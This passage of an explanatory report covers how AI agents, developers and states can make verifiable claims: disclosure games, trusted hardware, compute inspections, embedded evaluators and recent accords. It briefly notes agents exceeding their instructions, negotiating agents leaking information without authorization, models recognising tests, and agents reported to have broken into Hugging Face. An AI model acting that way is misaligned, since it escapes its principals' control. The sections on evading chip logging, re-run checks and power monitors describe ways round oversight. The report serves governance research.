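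SPIFFE, an older standard for identifying programs on a network, comes closer to checking the code. Before it issues a credential, its software can check the hash of the package the program came from. But Otsuka and colleagues conclude that all current mechanisms, including SPIFFE, authenticate the "container" and not its content, which includes the model's weights, its prompt and the intent behind its next action. An agent with valid credentials can still go outside its instructions immediately after it is authenticated. Some proposals tie identity more closely to the machine or the model. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) would bind an agent's login key to hardware, but its designers have not built it yet. Another design that Otsuka and colleagues describe includes a hash of the model in the agent's identity record, so changing the model invalidates the identity.

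The main protocols verify who an agent is, and sometimes what someone has allowed it to do, but not how it will behave. Identity can still support cooperation indirectly, because a wronged party needs to know whom to hold to a contract or avoid next time. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, adds registries for reputation and for validation by others. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents are final, although developers already use some draft standards. Because agents are software, an operator can also copy one and give the copy a new name, so a bad record is easy to escape unless it attaches to the person or company behind the agent.

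## Revealing only what an agreement needs

Proofs and attestation let an agent show others the truth about itself, but the agent still chooses whether to use them. Economists argue that it often will, even if the truth is unflattering, because others draw conclusions from its silence.

### Why silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of the argument in 1981. Suppose three agents each have a data file to sell, worth 120, 60 and 30 to a buyer. Each agent can prove its file's value at no cost, and nobody can fake a proof. The buyer pays whatever it expects a file to be worth.

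If nobody proves anything, the buyer pays the average, 70. The seller of the best file can get 120 by proving its value, so it does. The buyer then knows that a silent seller has one of the other two files, and pays 45. The seller of the middle file can now get 60 by proving its value, so it does too. That leaves only the worst file, for which the buyer pays 30. Through this process, which economists call unraveling, the buyer learns all three values although no rule required anyone to disclose them.

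Unraveling can stop early for several reasons. If a proof costs 40, the best seller still gains by supplying one, but the middle seller would be left with 20, so it stays silent and gets 45, the same as the worst seller. Unraveling can also stop if the buyer isn't sure that a silent seller could have proved anything. If three in five sellers can't prove their file's value, whatever it is, a silent seller may well have the best file. The buyer then pays about 62 for an unproven file, and the middle seller stays silent even if it could prove its value. This is a realistic worry with AI agents, since many can prove little about themselves.

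Buyers also have to be suspicious enough of silence. In a simple laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and without repeated feedback many receivers were not skeptical enough when senders disclosed nothing. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adds that AI designers may attract more users with flattery and signs of trustworthiness than with evidence that users can check.

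### When proof of strength exposes a secret

Unraveling also fails when a proof reveals something else that the other side can use. In Clifton's notation, an agent's private information is a pair (θ, *v*), where θ is its military strength and *v* is a secret technology. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) analyse a version in which *v* is the location of a weak point.

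In the territorial dispute, A demanded everything when it thought there was a three-in-four chance that B was weak, and a strong B fought and got 20 on average. Suppose B also has a weak point at one of two sites. If A strikes the right site, A gains 10 and B loses 15, but if A strikes the wrong site, A loses 12. A would lose 1 on average by guessing, so it doesn't strike.

If a strong B let A's inspectors in, A would demand only 80, leaving B with the same 20. But the inspectors would also find B's weak point, A would strike it, and B would end up with 5. A strong B therefore keeps the inspectors out. A weak B does too, so A learns nothing from a refusal and unraveling never starts. One time in four, the countries fight a war in which they lose a combined 40.

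AI agents that bargain for people face a milder version of this problem. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested such agents against a counterparty that followed fixed rules. When an agent had reached a deal without disclosing anything, adding a single disclosing sentence lowered its surplus by 0.30 to 0.32 on the benchmark's normalized scale. The agents often disclosed information on their own, in up to 42 per cent of runs. Code that blocked unauthorized agreements did nothing to stop this, because it didn't check the messages.

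### Disclosure on condition

With conditional disclosure, B reveals its information only if A has committed to an agreed outcome and to not exploiting what it learns. Suppose A commits to demanding 70 from a B that proves it is strong and 100 from a weak one, and to never striking the weak point. A strong B now gets 30 instead of 20, and a weak B still gets nothing. A's expected payoff rises from 85 to 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 70 = 92.5, and there is no war. If B didn't have to prove its strength, a weak B would claim to be strong and collect 30. A strong B that disclosed without A's commitment would get 5.

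DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general result. After learning its own private information, each player submits a commitment device, which decides whom to reveal that information to and which action to take. Both decisions can depend on the other players' devices. A set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, meaning that some joint plan, which can depend on everyone's true private information and on shared random numbers, produces it.
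- It is interim individually rational. This means that the other players have some way of punishing each player that would leave it with no more than its agreed payoff, whatever its private information and however well it responds.

For example, the worst B can do to A is fight whatever A demands. A then expects 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55, so any agreement must give A at least 55 on average.

The devices used to prove the theorem work like the program that cooperates only with a copy of itself. If every player submits the agreed device, they all reveal their private information and carry out the plan. If one player submits something else, the others share their information only with each other and punish the deviator, which might escape the punishment if it knew what they know. The punishment works whatever the deviator's own private information is, so the others don't need to learn it.

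An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covers players who can make conditional commitments but can't prove their private information. These players can reach only outcomes in which nobody gains by misreporting, which rules out giving more to a strong B than to a weak one. Verified disclosure removes that restriction, and making disclosure conditional prevents others from exploiting what a player reveals. The new theorem still assumes that players can't fake a disclosure, that everyone trusts the source of shared random numbers, and that the devices bind the players.

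Sometimes a simpler remedy is enough, which is to let agents reveal only part of the truth. If B could prove its strength without showing its weak point, a strong B could do so safely, and A would treat a B that offered no proof as weak. But DiGiovanni and Clifton show that this isn't always enough. In their example, a village's warriors are camped on a mountain, and they are stronger the higher their camp is. The enemy wants to land paratroopers close to the camp, while the village wants them to land far from the village. Low camps therefore stay hidden. With the costs of war they chose, about 62 per cent of possible camps stay hidden, and all of those cases end in war.

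### A program that reveals on condition

Devices that recognize only exact copies are fragile, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt Oesterheld's copying program, which sometimes cooperates without looking. For two players, their version works roughly like this:

```
to decide whether to reveal private information:
    with probability ε: reveal it
    otherwise: reveal it only if the opponent's program would reveal
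        its own information and act as the agreement requires

to choose an action:
    if the opponent's program does not reveal: punish
    with probability ε: play the agreed action
    otherwise: play it if the opponent's program would, and punish if not
```

The programs simulate each other and share a random number at each level of simulation. The chain ends when the number falls below ε at two levels in a row. Copies of this program always carry out the agreement. A player that submits a different program can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 23 per cent when ε is 0.1 and 2 per cent when it is 0.01. But the chain runs for about 110 levels on average when ε is 0.1, and about 10,100 when it is 0.01. Since the number of simulations multiplies from level to level, the program shows that conditional disclosure is possible in principle but not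 that it is practical.

An agent that shows its source code so that others can check its commitments may also expose private information contained in that code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the commitments and the private information in separate modules, but a neural network may not be divided this way. They also suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the commitment devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

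### Inspecting and then forgetting

The sealed box also helps with A's promise not to strike the weak point. B can't verify a promise not to do something by checking a single machine. But if A's negotiating agent learns the location inside the box and the box then erases it, B doesn't need the promise, because A never has the information to misuse.

Inventors have the same problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the two sides' agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't.

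Suppose an invention is worth 100 with an investor's backing and 40 without it. An inventor who fears theft shows nothing and gets 40. If the two parties' agents instead examine the invention inside the protected environment and split the extra 60 evenly, the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure followed by a deal is the only equilibrium of their model if the agents serve their principals faithfully and the hardware is secure enough for the value at stake. Some agent errors are tolerable if the investor's agent has a spending cap and the inventor's agent rejects low offers.

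It is less clear how valuable a secret the hardware can protect. The proposal divides the secret among several hardware providers, so that a certain number of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose three must collude, each breach has a 50% chance of being detected, and each provider would pay a $1 million penalty if caught. If detecting one breach exposes all three providers, the arrangement can protect a secret worth up to $21 million. But the paper's derivation starts from a formula in which the providers pay only if all three breaches are detected, which gives a limit of about $430,000, and the printed steps don't reconcile the two. Either limit would be much lower for an operator that could tamper unnoticed with a server in its own office, and Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding evidence of the machine's location.

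Zero-knowledge proofs of selected facts may not be enough. A buyer who sees proof that something lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel may think it is a forklift when it is an elephant. The fact being proved can also be valuable in itself. During the Second World War, for example, news that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have helped its rivals. Proofs suit the territorial dispute better, because A already knows that it needs to ask about B's strength.

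*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) gives a game-theoretic model of players that can choose to forget and let others see that they have done so. In one example, which is close to the territorial dispute, each country sends a general to inspect the other's base, and the generals negotiate and then forget what they saw. Forgetting can also benefit the one who forgets. A shop that remembers its customers can charge more tomorrow to someone who bought today, so customers are less willing to buy today. In the paper's example, the most a customer would pay is the same on both days and is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. Over the two days, the shop earns 0.45 on average if it remembers the customer and 0.5 if it forgets.

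*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, simulated a market in which language-model agents bought passages from research papers. When the agents could read passages before buying, instead of seeing only titles, GPT-4 and Llama 2 bought only the best passage 17 to 18 per cent more often. GPT-3.5 improved by about 5 per cent. The market's software erased the passages that agents read but didn't buy, so the experiment tested the agents' judgement and not whether a buyer could cheat by keeping them.

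Inspection can also reward a seller for leaving out part of the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which a buyer thinks an event has a 10 per cent chance. One fact raises the estimate to 40 per cent, and a second lowers it to 20. Under a standard scoring rule, the first fact alone seems twice as valuable to the buyer as both together, so the seller leaves out the second. Their remedy, which they have built into a working server, lets the buyer's agent also buy information about the information on offer and consider it when deciding.

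### Has the information really gone?

Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that an agent could keep hidden copies unless technology prevents it. Trusted hardware can prevent some copying, but Forough and colleagues warn that an operator may be able to restore a protected machine to an earlier snapshot unless the system can detect that its state is out of date. The operator may also learn something from how long the negotiation lasted or which tools the agents called, even if it can't read their messages. Deletion also can't hide what the outcome reveals. If A agrees to take 70, for example, it knows that B is strong.

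Ordinary agents also need to be able to forget. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) describes a benchmark that asks the same question after two versions of a conversation, one of which includes a request to forget the answer. An agent passes only if it can answer after the version without the request and can't after the version with it, which distinguishes forgetting from never having stored the fact. The benchmark also tries to extract the fact with five kinds of attack. It can detect an agent that still reveals the fact, but not an owner who keeps a copy elsewhere.

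### Would agents trust the box?

A secure box doesn't help if the agents inside it stay guarded. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) first tried such protected negotiations in the strategy game Diplomacy. They expected language models to form more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models couldn't tell whether they were safe. They had ten models answer a buyer's questions about inventions, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it disclosed. The average was 0.303 when the prompt said there was no trusted hardware and 0.445 when it said there was. The average rose only to 0.468 when a tool reported a successful attestation, but fell to 0.091 when the tool reported a failed one. All ten models disclosed less after a failure, while seven disclosed more after a success. The other three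 disclosed less after a success, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 0.531.

The models reacted sensibly to a warning, but an unsupported claim in the prompt affected them more than the evidence meant to support it. A buyer could exploit this just by claiming to use trusted hardware. Ordinary software could check the attestation before giving the model the secret, but the model would still have to decide how freely to talk once inside the trusted hardware. The experiment did not use real trusted hardware or attestations, so it shows how models respond to claims of safety, not how well a protected negotiation would go.

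### Several fair agreements

The theorem guarantees that good agreements exist, but it doesn't specify which one to use. DiGiovanni and Clifton's version of the war example divides the territory according to each side's chance of winning. With the numbers used here, a strong B gets 40 and a weak B gets 20, while A gets 75 on average. B could call this fair because it follows the odds. A could object that it could expect 85 by demanding everything, and propose the deal that gives it 92.5. Both deals meet the theorem's conditions.

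If B's device accepts only the first deal and A's accepts only the second, each treats the other as a deviator. Nobody discloses anything, and B's device punishes A by fighting whether B is strong or weak, so war is certain. A then gets 55 on average, which is worse than with no devices, because a weak B would have given in and war would have happened only one time in four.

Clifton suggests that agents could prepare for this with layered commitments, so that if their first commitments clash, they try to resolve it through a second bargaining process, and so on. But each agent must be able to recognize the other's fallback. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained neural networks will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate in advance.

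## Verifiable claims between developers and between states

Developers who want their agents to understand each other's commitments must also make agreements among themselves and be able to rely on each other. A company may promise to test its models thoroughly, or a state may promise not to train a model above a certain size, but neither promise reassures a rival that cannot check it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposes ways for developers to make verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be judged from evidence and arguments. This standard is looser than mathematical proof, and it applies to the actions of organizations as well as programs.

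### Why proof could reduce corner-cutting

Brundage and colleagues argue that better evidence would reduce the pressure to cut corners to get ahead of competitors. For example, they want a developer to be able to tell whether its competitors are following best practices.

Suppose two developers each decide whether to finish their safety tests before releasing a model. If both finish, each gets 3, and if both skip the tests, each gets 1. If only one finishes, its rival reaches the market first and gets 2, while the careful developer gets 0. A developer that thinks its rival will test with probability *p* expects 3*p* from testing and 1 + *p* from skipping, so it tests only if *p* is above one-half. If each puts the chance at 40 per cent, both skip the tests, although each would prefer that both test. If each could prove to the other that it was testing, both would test.

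Evidence alone isn't enough if the rewards for being first are large enough. If a developer that skips the tests while its rival finishes them gets 4 instead of 2, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each does better by skipping the tests, whatever it learns about the other. A penalty of more than 1 for skipping would make testing the better choice, but someone has to detect the breach first. Brundage and colleagues accept that verification isn't enough by itself, and that governments and standards bodies also have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

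"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) describes three kinds of mechanisms for making developers' claims verifiable. The institutional mechanisms are third-party audits, red teaming (looking for ways to misuse or break a system), bounties for people who find bias and safety flaws, and sharing information about AI incidents. The software mechanisms are audit trails that record how developers built and used a system, interpretability, and machine learning methods that protect private data. The hardware mechanisms are secure processors, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for computing power that academics can use to test companies' claims.

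Several verification methods now exist in some form. Secure processors can attest to which model they are running, and outside evaluators have begun working inside AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Most proposals for checking agreements between states are now based on measuring computing power.

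### Declaring the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave the first detailed design for checking large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Such a run needs many specialised chips for weeks or months, so it is hard to hide. But the chips look the same whether they are training a harmless model or a dangerous one, so an inspector has to find out what they computed. The design could check compliance with rules about the total amount of computation, the training data, the training settings or the finished model's test scores.

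The process starts with a directory of who owns each chip. Shavit points out that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Monitors could count the chips as they leave the factory and track them to their final owner. If any went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

This would catch an owner that declares fewer chips than it bought. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider it feasible because few companies supply the essential parts and equipment. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. In the worst case, they argue, an agreement could halt production of new chips.

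The directory would miss chips sold before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but it could identify the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Existing information could therefore supply much of the ownership record, but an international directory that rivals could inspect is still a proposal.

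### Logging the run

The chips would then record evidence of what they do. During training, each chip holds an up-to-date piece of the model's weights. In Shavit's design, firmware pauses the chip at random moments, copies its piece of the weights to the owner's storage, and saves a hash of the copy. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew them in advance could swap in other weights. The inspector sees only the hash until it asks the owner for the matching piece, so the log doesn't reveal the model.

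The logs would reveal whether a declared chip took part in an undeclared run. But AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to tell which jobs to log. Until someone finds one, owners would need permission to exempt some chips from logging. Remote attestation could show that a chip runs the logging firmware, but a state may be able to forge reports from chips it holds, or get a chip maker to disable the logging.

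Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that some of the security features needed for chip-based logging are already common in AI chips. They expect that a determined state could get around such logging until engineers solve several remaining problems, including how to confirm that a chip's physical layout matches its published design.

### Sampling the chips

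Because an owner might tamper with the logs, inspectors would visit some chips or have them sent to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. They wouldn't need to inspect every chip, since one log from a forbidden run is enough to expose it.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 1.27 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about 220 times as many as Chinchilla's. A run of that size would take about 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips one year. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the probability that it has saved at least one in the past 30 days is 1 − *e*⁻³, or 95 per cent. If an owner of 100,000 chips uses 4,000 of them for a forbidden run, about 3.8 per cent of its chips will therefore hold incriminating snapshots. Inspecting five randomly chosen chips a month, or 60 over the year, would have a 1 − 0.962⁶⁰, or about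 90 per cent, chance of catching the run.

A snapshot from before the run passes the limit doesn't prove a breach, because the owner could have stopped there. The calculation therefore applies to runs that continue to twice the limit, and inspectors who want to catch smaller breaches have to use a lower threshold. Sampling also becomes impractical for small runs. To catch a run the size of GPT-3's among the same 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips a year.

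Owners could also pool a few chips each, so that an inspector who audits one owner finds little. Shavit proposes sampling from the whole world's stock of chips instead. He estimates that catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors doing 1,000 each. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Epoch AI already counts twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, which would roughly double the number of inspections if those chips were as fast as he assumed.

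The sampling arithmetic is sound, and inspectors could practise physical checks now. But they would learn little about past training from today's chips, which don't keep the necessary logs. Shavit would treat a refusal to take part as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. Buyers similarly draw conclusions from a seller's silence.

### Re-running parts of the training

A hash in a log doesn't show which training run produced it. The owner therefore keeps a transcript of the training data in order, the settings and a series of saved weights, and gives the inspector hashes of these. To check the transcript, the inspector picks pairs of consecutive saved weights, repeats the training between them, and tests whether the result is close to what the owner recorded. An exact match isn't possible because of hardware differences.

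The re-run would happen on a *trusted cluster*, a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The owner would load the real data and weights there, and the inspector would learn only whether they match the earlier hashes, pass the check and comply with the rules.

Re-running random segments of a training transcript, like sampling a model's layers, would probably expose a transcript that is false in many places but could easily miss a single false segment. An owner could also make up a different training history that ends in the same weights, or claim that the logged weights were the random starting point. Shavit suggests generating the starting weights from a short published seed, so that inspectors can check them, and having owners commit to their data and settings before training begins. Owners can't commit to the data in advance in online reinforcement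 learning, because the data is produced during training.

Researchers have already found ways to fool the method that Shavit's proposal builds on. A state might also spend more on faking a transcript than the original training cost, which makes its fakes harder to detect than a model thief's. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to detect data and code designed to fool partial re-running. Cryptographic proofs of training would remove the need for a trusted cluster, but they are far too slow for a whole large training run. Re-running can therefore expose a careless false declaration, but it isn't yet strong evidence that a determined rival's declaration is true.

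### Watching the known data centers

An owner that honestly reports one training run could still do another on the same machines between declared jobs. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that declared work matches the owner's description from checking that it accounts for everything a known data center does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an inspector capture, hash and timestamp all traffic into and out of a data center. If the owner can later show that its declared jobs produced that traffic, the inspector has evidence that the data center did nothing else. The method doesn't show whether the declared jobs were allowed.

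Another approach measures the electricity the chips use. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured false alarms in November on one Nvidia H200 chip, using a current probe that the operator couldn't touch. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, which consisted of a language model answering requests and the chip sitting idle. The detector flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of forbidden training.

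The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows of hidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. Two earlier detectors that had learned from examples of training did well overall but caught as little as 43 per cent of some disguised training.

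The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm gives only a rough rate, but at that rate a data center with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a way to combine signals from many chips. The test model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters. The greatest danger is that an operator could corrupt the recordings of permitted work, which can make the detector miss training without raising any alarm on honest work. Inspectors can expose some of these failures, but not all, by checking that the detector still flags training they run themselves. Current monitoring works well in the laboratory on one chip with clean recordings, but nobody has shown that it works across a data center run by a hostile state.

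### Looking for hidden data centers

These checks all fail if the forbidden run takes place in a building the inspectors don't know about. Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. Heat and electricity use provide further clues, though neither can distinguish training from other heavy computing. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips.

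The 4,000 chips in the sampling example would use about 4 megawatts, so they could exceed the agreement's limit in a year without reaching the size that satellites reliably detect. Better algorithms make this worse by reducing the computation a dangerous model needs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention goes to controlling known chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of any agreement to fail as the limit falls. Tracking new chips helps, because if none can leave the monitored system, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

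Hidden sites also need staff, some of whom may talk. Baker and colleagues include people in a scheme of six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips' own logs | Chip suppliers may not be trustworthy |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
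| Analog sensors | Power and other physical measurements | Needs a trusted cluster and further research |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many staff know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Other countries can't easily check it |

If two independent layers of verification each catch half of all violations, together they catch three-quarters. But a cheat can choose the kind of violation that is least likely to be caught. If an agreement catches 95 per cent of false declarations and 20 per cent of hidden data centers, a state that wants to break it will build a hidden data center. The layers also may not be independent, since a state that keeps its staff silent could weaken both the whistleblower programs and the interviews.

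Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, because they need little new technology. The whole scheme covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it doesn't cover small models. Shavit adds that once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy its weights without detection.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Voluntary commitments in 2026 focused on letting outsiders into the companies. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checking only the finished model is not enough, because a model can cause harm inside the company before release, the risk also depends on the company's procedures, and models may recognise tests. Apollo Research says that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face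 incident.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing evaluators into the laboratories, and OpenAI promised to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company says it can't publish all of its safety evidence, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who report their conclusions.

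UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* relays a TechCrunch report on the arrangement. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't block their publications, but it can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly that it removed something and whether it thinks the request was justified. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need its permission to publish.

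Outside evaluators had to negotiate for this freedom. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it didn't want to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic had chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

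OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

A rival can read METR's findings, and they are stronger evidence than a company's description of itself because METR is free to publish bad news. But the rival can't repeat the tests or see the underlying records, so its confidence in the findings depends on how much it trusts METR. A government that distrusts American institutions may not give the findings much weight. The agreements also cover only the companies that sign them, so Anthropic can't tell from METR's work in its own offices whether a competitor is cutting corners.

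### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page, commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses both, and an independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

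National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary. The accord imposes no penalties and appoints no agency to supervise compliance. It also names no auditors and sets no technical standard for what they must test, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

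A competitor could check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but it could learn little about what the auditor finds, because the reports go to the company's own board committee. In the testing game, knowing that a rival had hired an auditor would tell a developer little about whether the rival had finished its tests. The accord would give better evidence if the signers agreed on common tests and published the results. Its lack of penalties matters more if a developer gains by being the only one to skip its tests than if developers want to be careful as long as their rivals are.

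### The dialogue between the United States and China

Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the US and China would begin talks by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover best practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

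Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. None of these reports mentions inspections, shared logs or any other way to check compliance.

A promise about military decisions is also especially hard to verify. Software settings could determine whether the same weapon waits for a person's approval or acts alone, and neither military will readily open its command systems to the other. An incident channel could produce some evidence over time. Each side could check whether the other discloses incidents that both know about, and trust its later reports more or less accordingly. For now, the dialogue gives each government a statement of the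 other's intentions and a way to ask questions.

### Making restraint credible

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could persuade adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Without that assurance, a state that expected AI to give the US overwhelming power might attack first. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily provide such power, but a rival's fear of it could be enough to cause a war.

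The same difficulty arose with country B's promise in the territorial dispute, which B would have no reason to keep once it became stronger. A state can make a promise more credible by accepting a penalty for breaking it, for example by staking its reputation on a public pledge. Suppose the US would lose 50 by breaking a pledge. That would deter it if it stood to gain 30, but not if AI raised the gain to 500. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add that US intentions could change, since new leaders take office and power may change those who hold it. Evidence of its present intentions may therefore be a poor guide to its future ones.

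"Foreclosure guarantees" are actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the US to threaten a rival's survival even if it wanted to. These would still hold if US intentions changed, but the strongest versions rely on technology that doesn't exist yet. Another option is to write respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how a model should behave. A rival could read such a document, but would need attestation or some other check to know that the US military's models follow it.

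Reassuring a rival is easier if it is unsure whether the US will gain overwhelming power. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the US used such power against it, and 20 by fighting a preventive war that removed the danger. It attacks if it thinks the probability that the US will use such power against it is above 20 per cent. If it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI can provide such power, a 70 per cent chance that the US would then get it, and a 60 per cent chance that the US would then use it, the overall probability is about 25 per cent, and it attacks. Evidence that lowers the last estimate to 40 per cent lowers the overall probability to about 17 per cent, which is enough to prevent the war. If the rival were certain that the US would gain such power, the same evidence would leave the probability at 40 per cent, and it would still attack.

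## Revealed weaknesses as targets

A state that admits inspectors to reassure a rival may also show the rival where to attack. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons can see how well it is defended. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons. Arms races pose the same puzzle as wars, because both sides could avoid the costs by settling. The usual explanation for why they don't settle is that each side fears secret cheating, but a state could end that fear by giving inspectors enough access. Coe and Vaynman conclude that this much access must be dangerous.

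### Enough to assure, but not enough to endanger

In one model of arms control, state B can arm and state A can monitor it. If B lets A's monitors in, A is more likely to detect an attempt to arm, but A may also do better in a conflict. For a deal to hold, detection must therefore be likely enough that B would rather comply than arm in secret, and A must not learn so much that it would rather exploit its knowledge than keep the deal.

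Suppose the two states dispute something worth 100. Without a deal, B would try to arm, and A would respond with an arms race that leaves A with 55 and B with 35. A deal would save the 10 that the arms race wastes. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 3 and succeeds one time in five, in which case B gets 80. If the attempt fails, the deal continues unless A detects the attempt and starts the arms race. A's satellites and spies alone would detect a failed attempt 30 per cent of the time.

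Monitors raise that chance, but suppose that for every 10 percentage points they add, A also learns enough to shift 1 point of the arms-race payoffs from B to itself. At a 60 per cent chance of detection, the race is then worth 58 to A and 32 to B. A won't accept a deal worth less than 58, which leaves B at most 42. If B arms secretly, it gets 0.2 × 80 − 3 + 0.8 × (0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × 42) = 41.8 on average. If B instead expels the monitors and arms openly, A loses the advantage monitoring gave it, and B gets 0.2 × 80 − 3 + 0.8 × 35 = 41. Both are less than the 42 B can get by keeping the deal, so the deal holds.

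Now suppose the same extra detection shifts 2 points instead of 1. The table gives B's payoffs in both cases. Expelling the monitors is worth 41 to B in every row.

| Chance of detection | 1 point: keep the deal | 1 point: arm secretly | 2 points: keep the deal | 2 points: arm secretly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43 | 43.4 | 41 | 41.8 |
| 60% | 42 | 41.8 | 39 | 39.4 |
| 70% | 41 | 40.2 | 37 | 37 |
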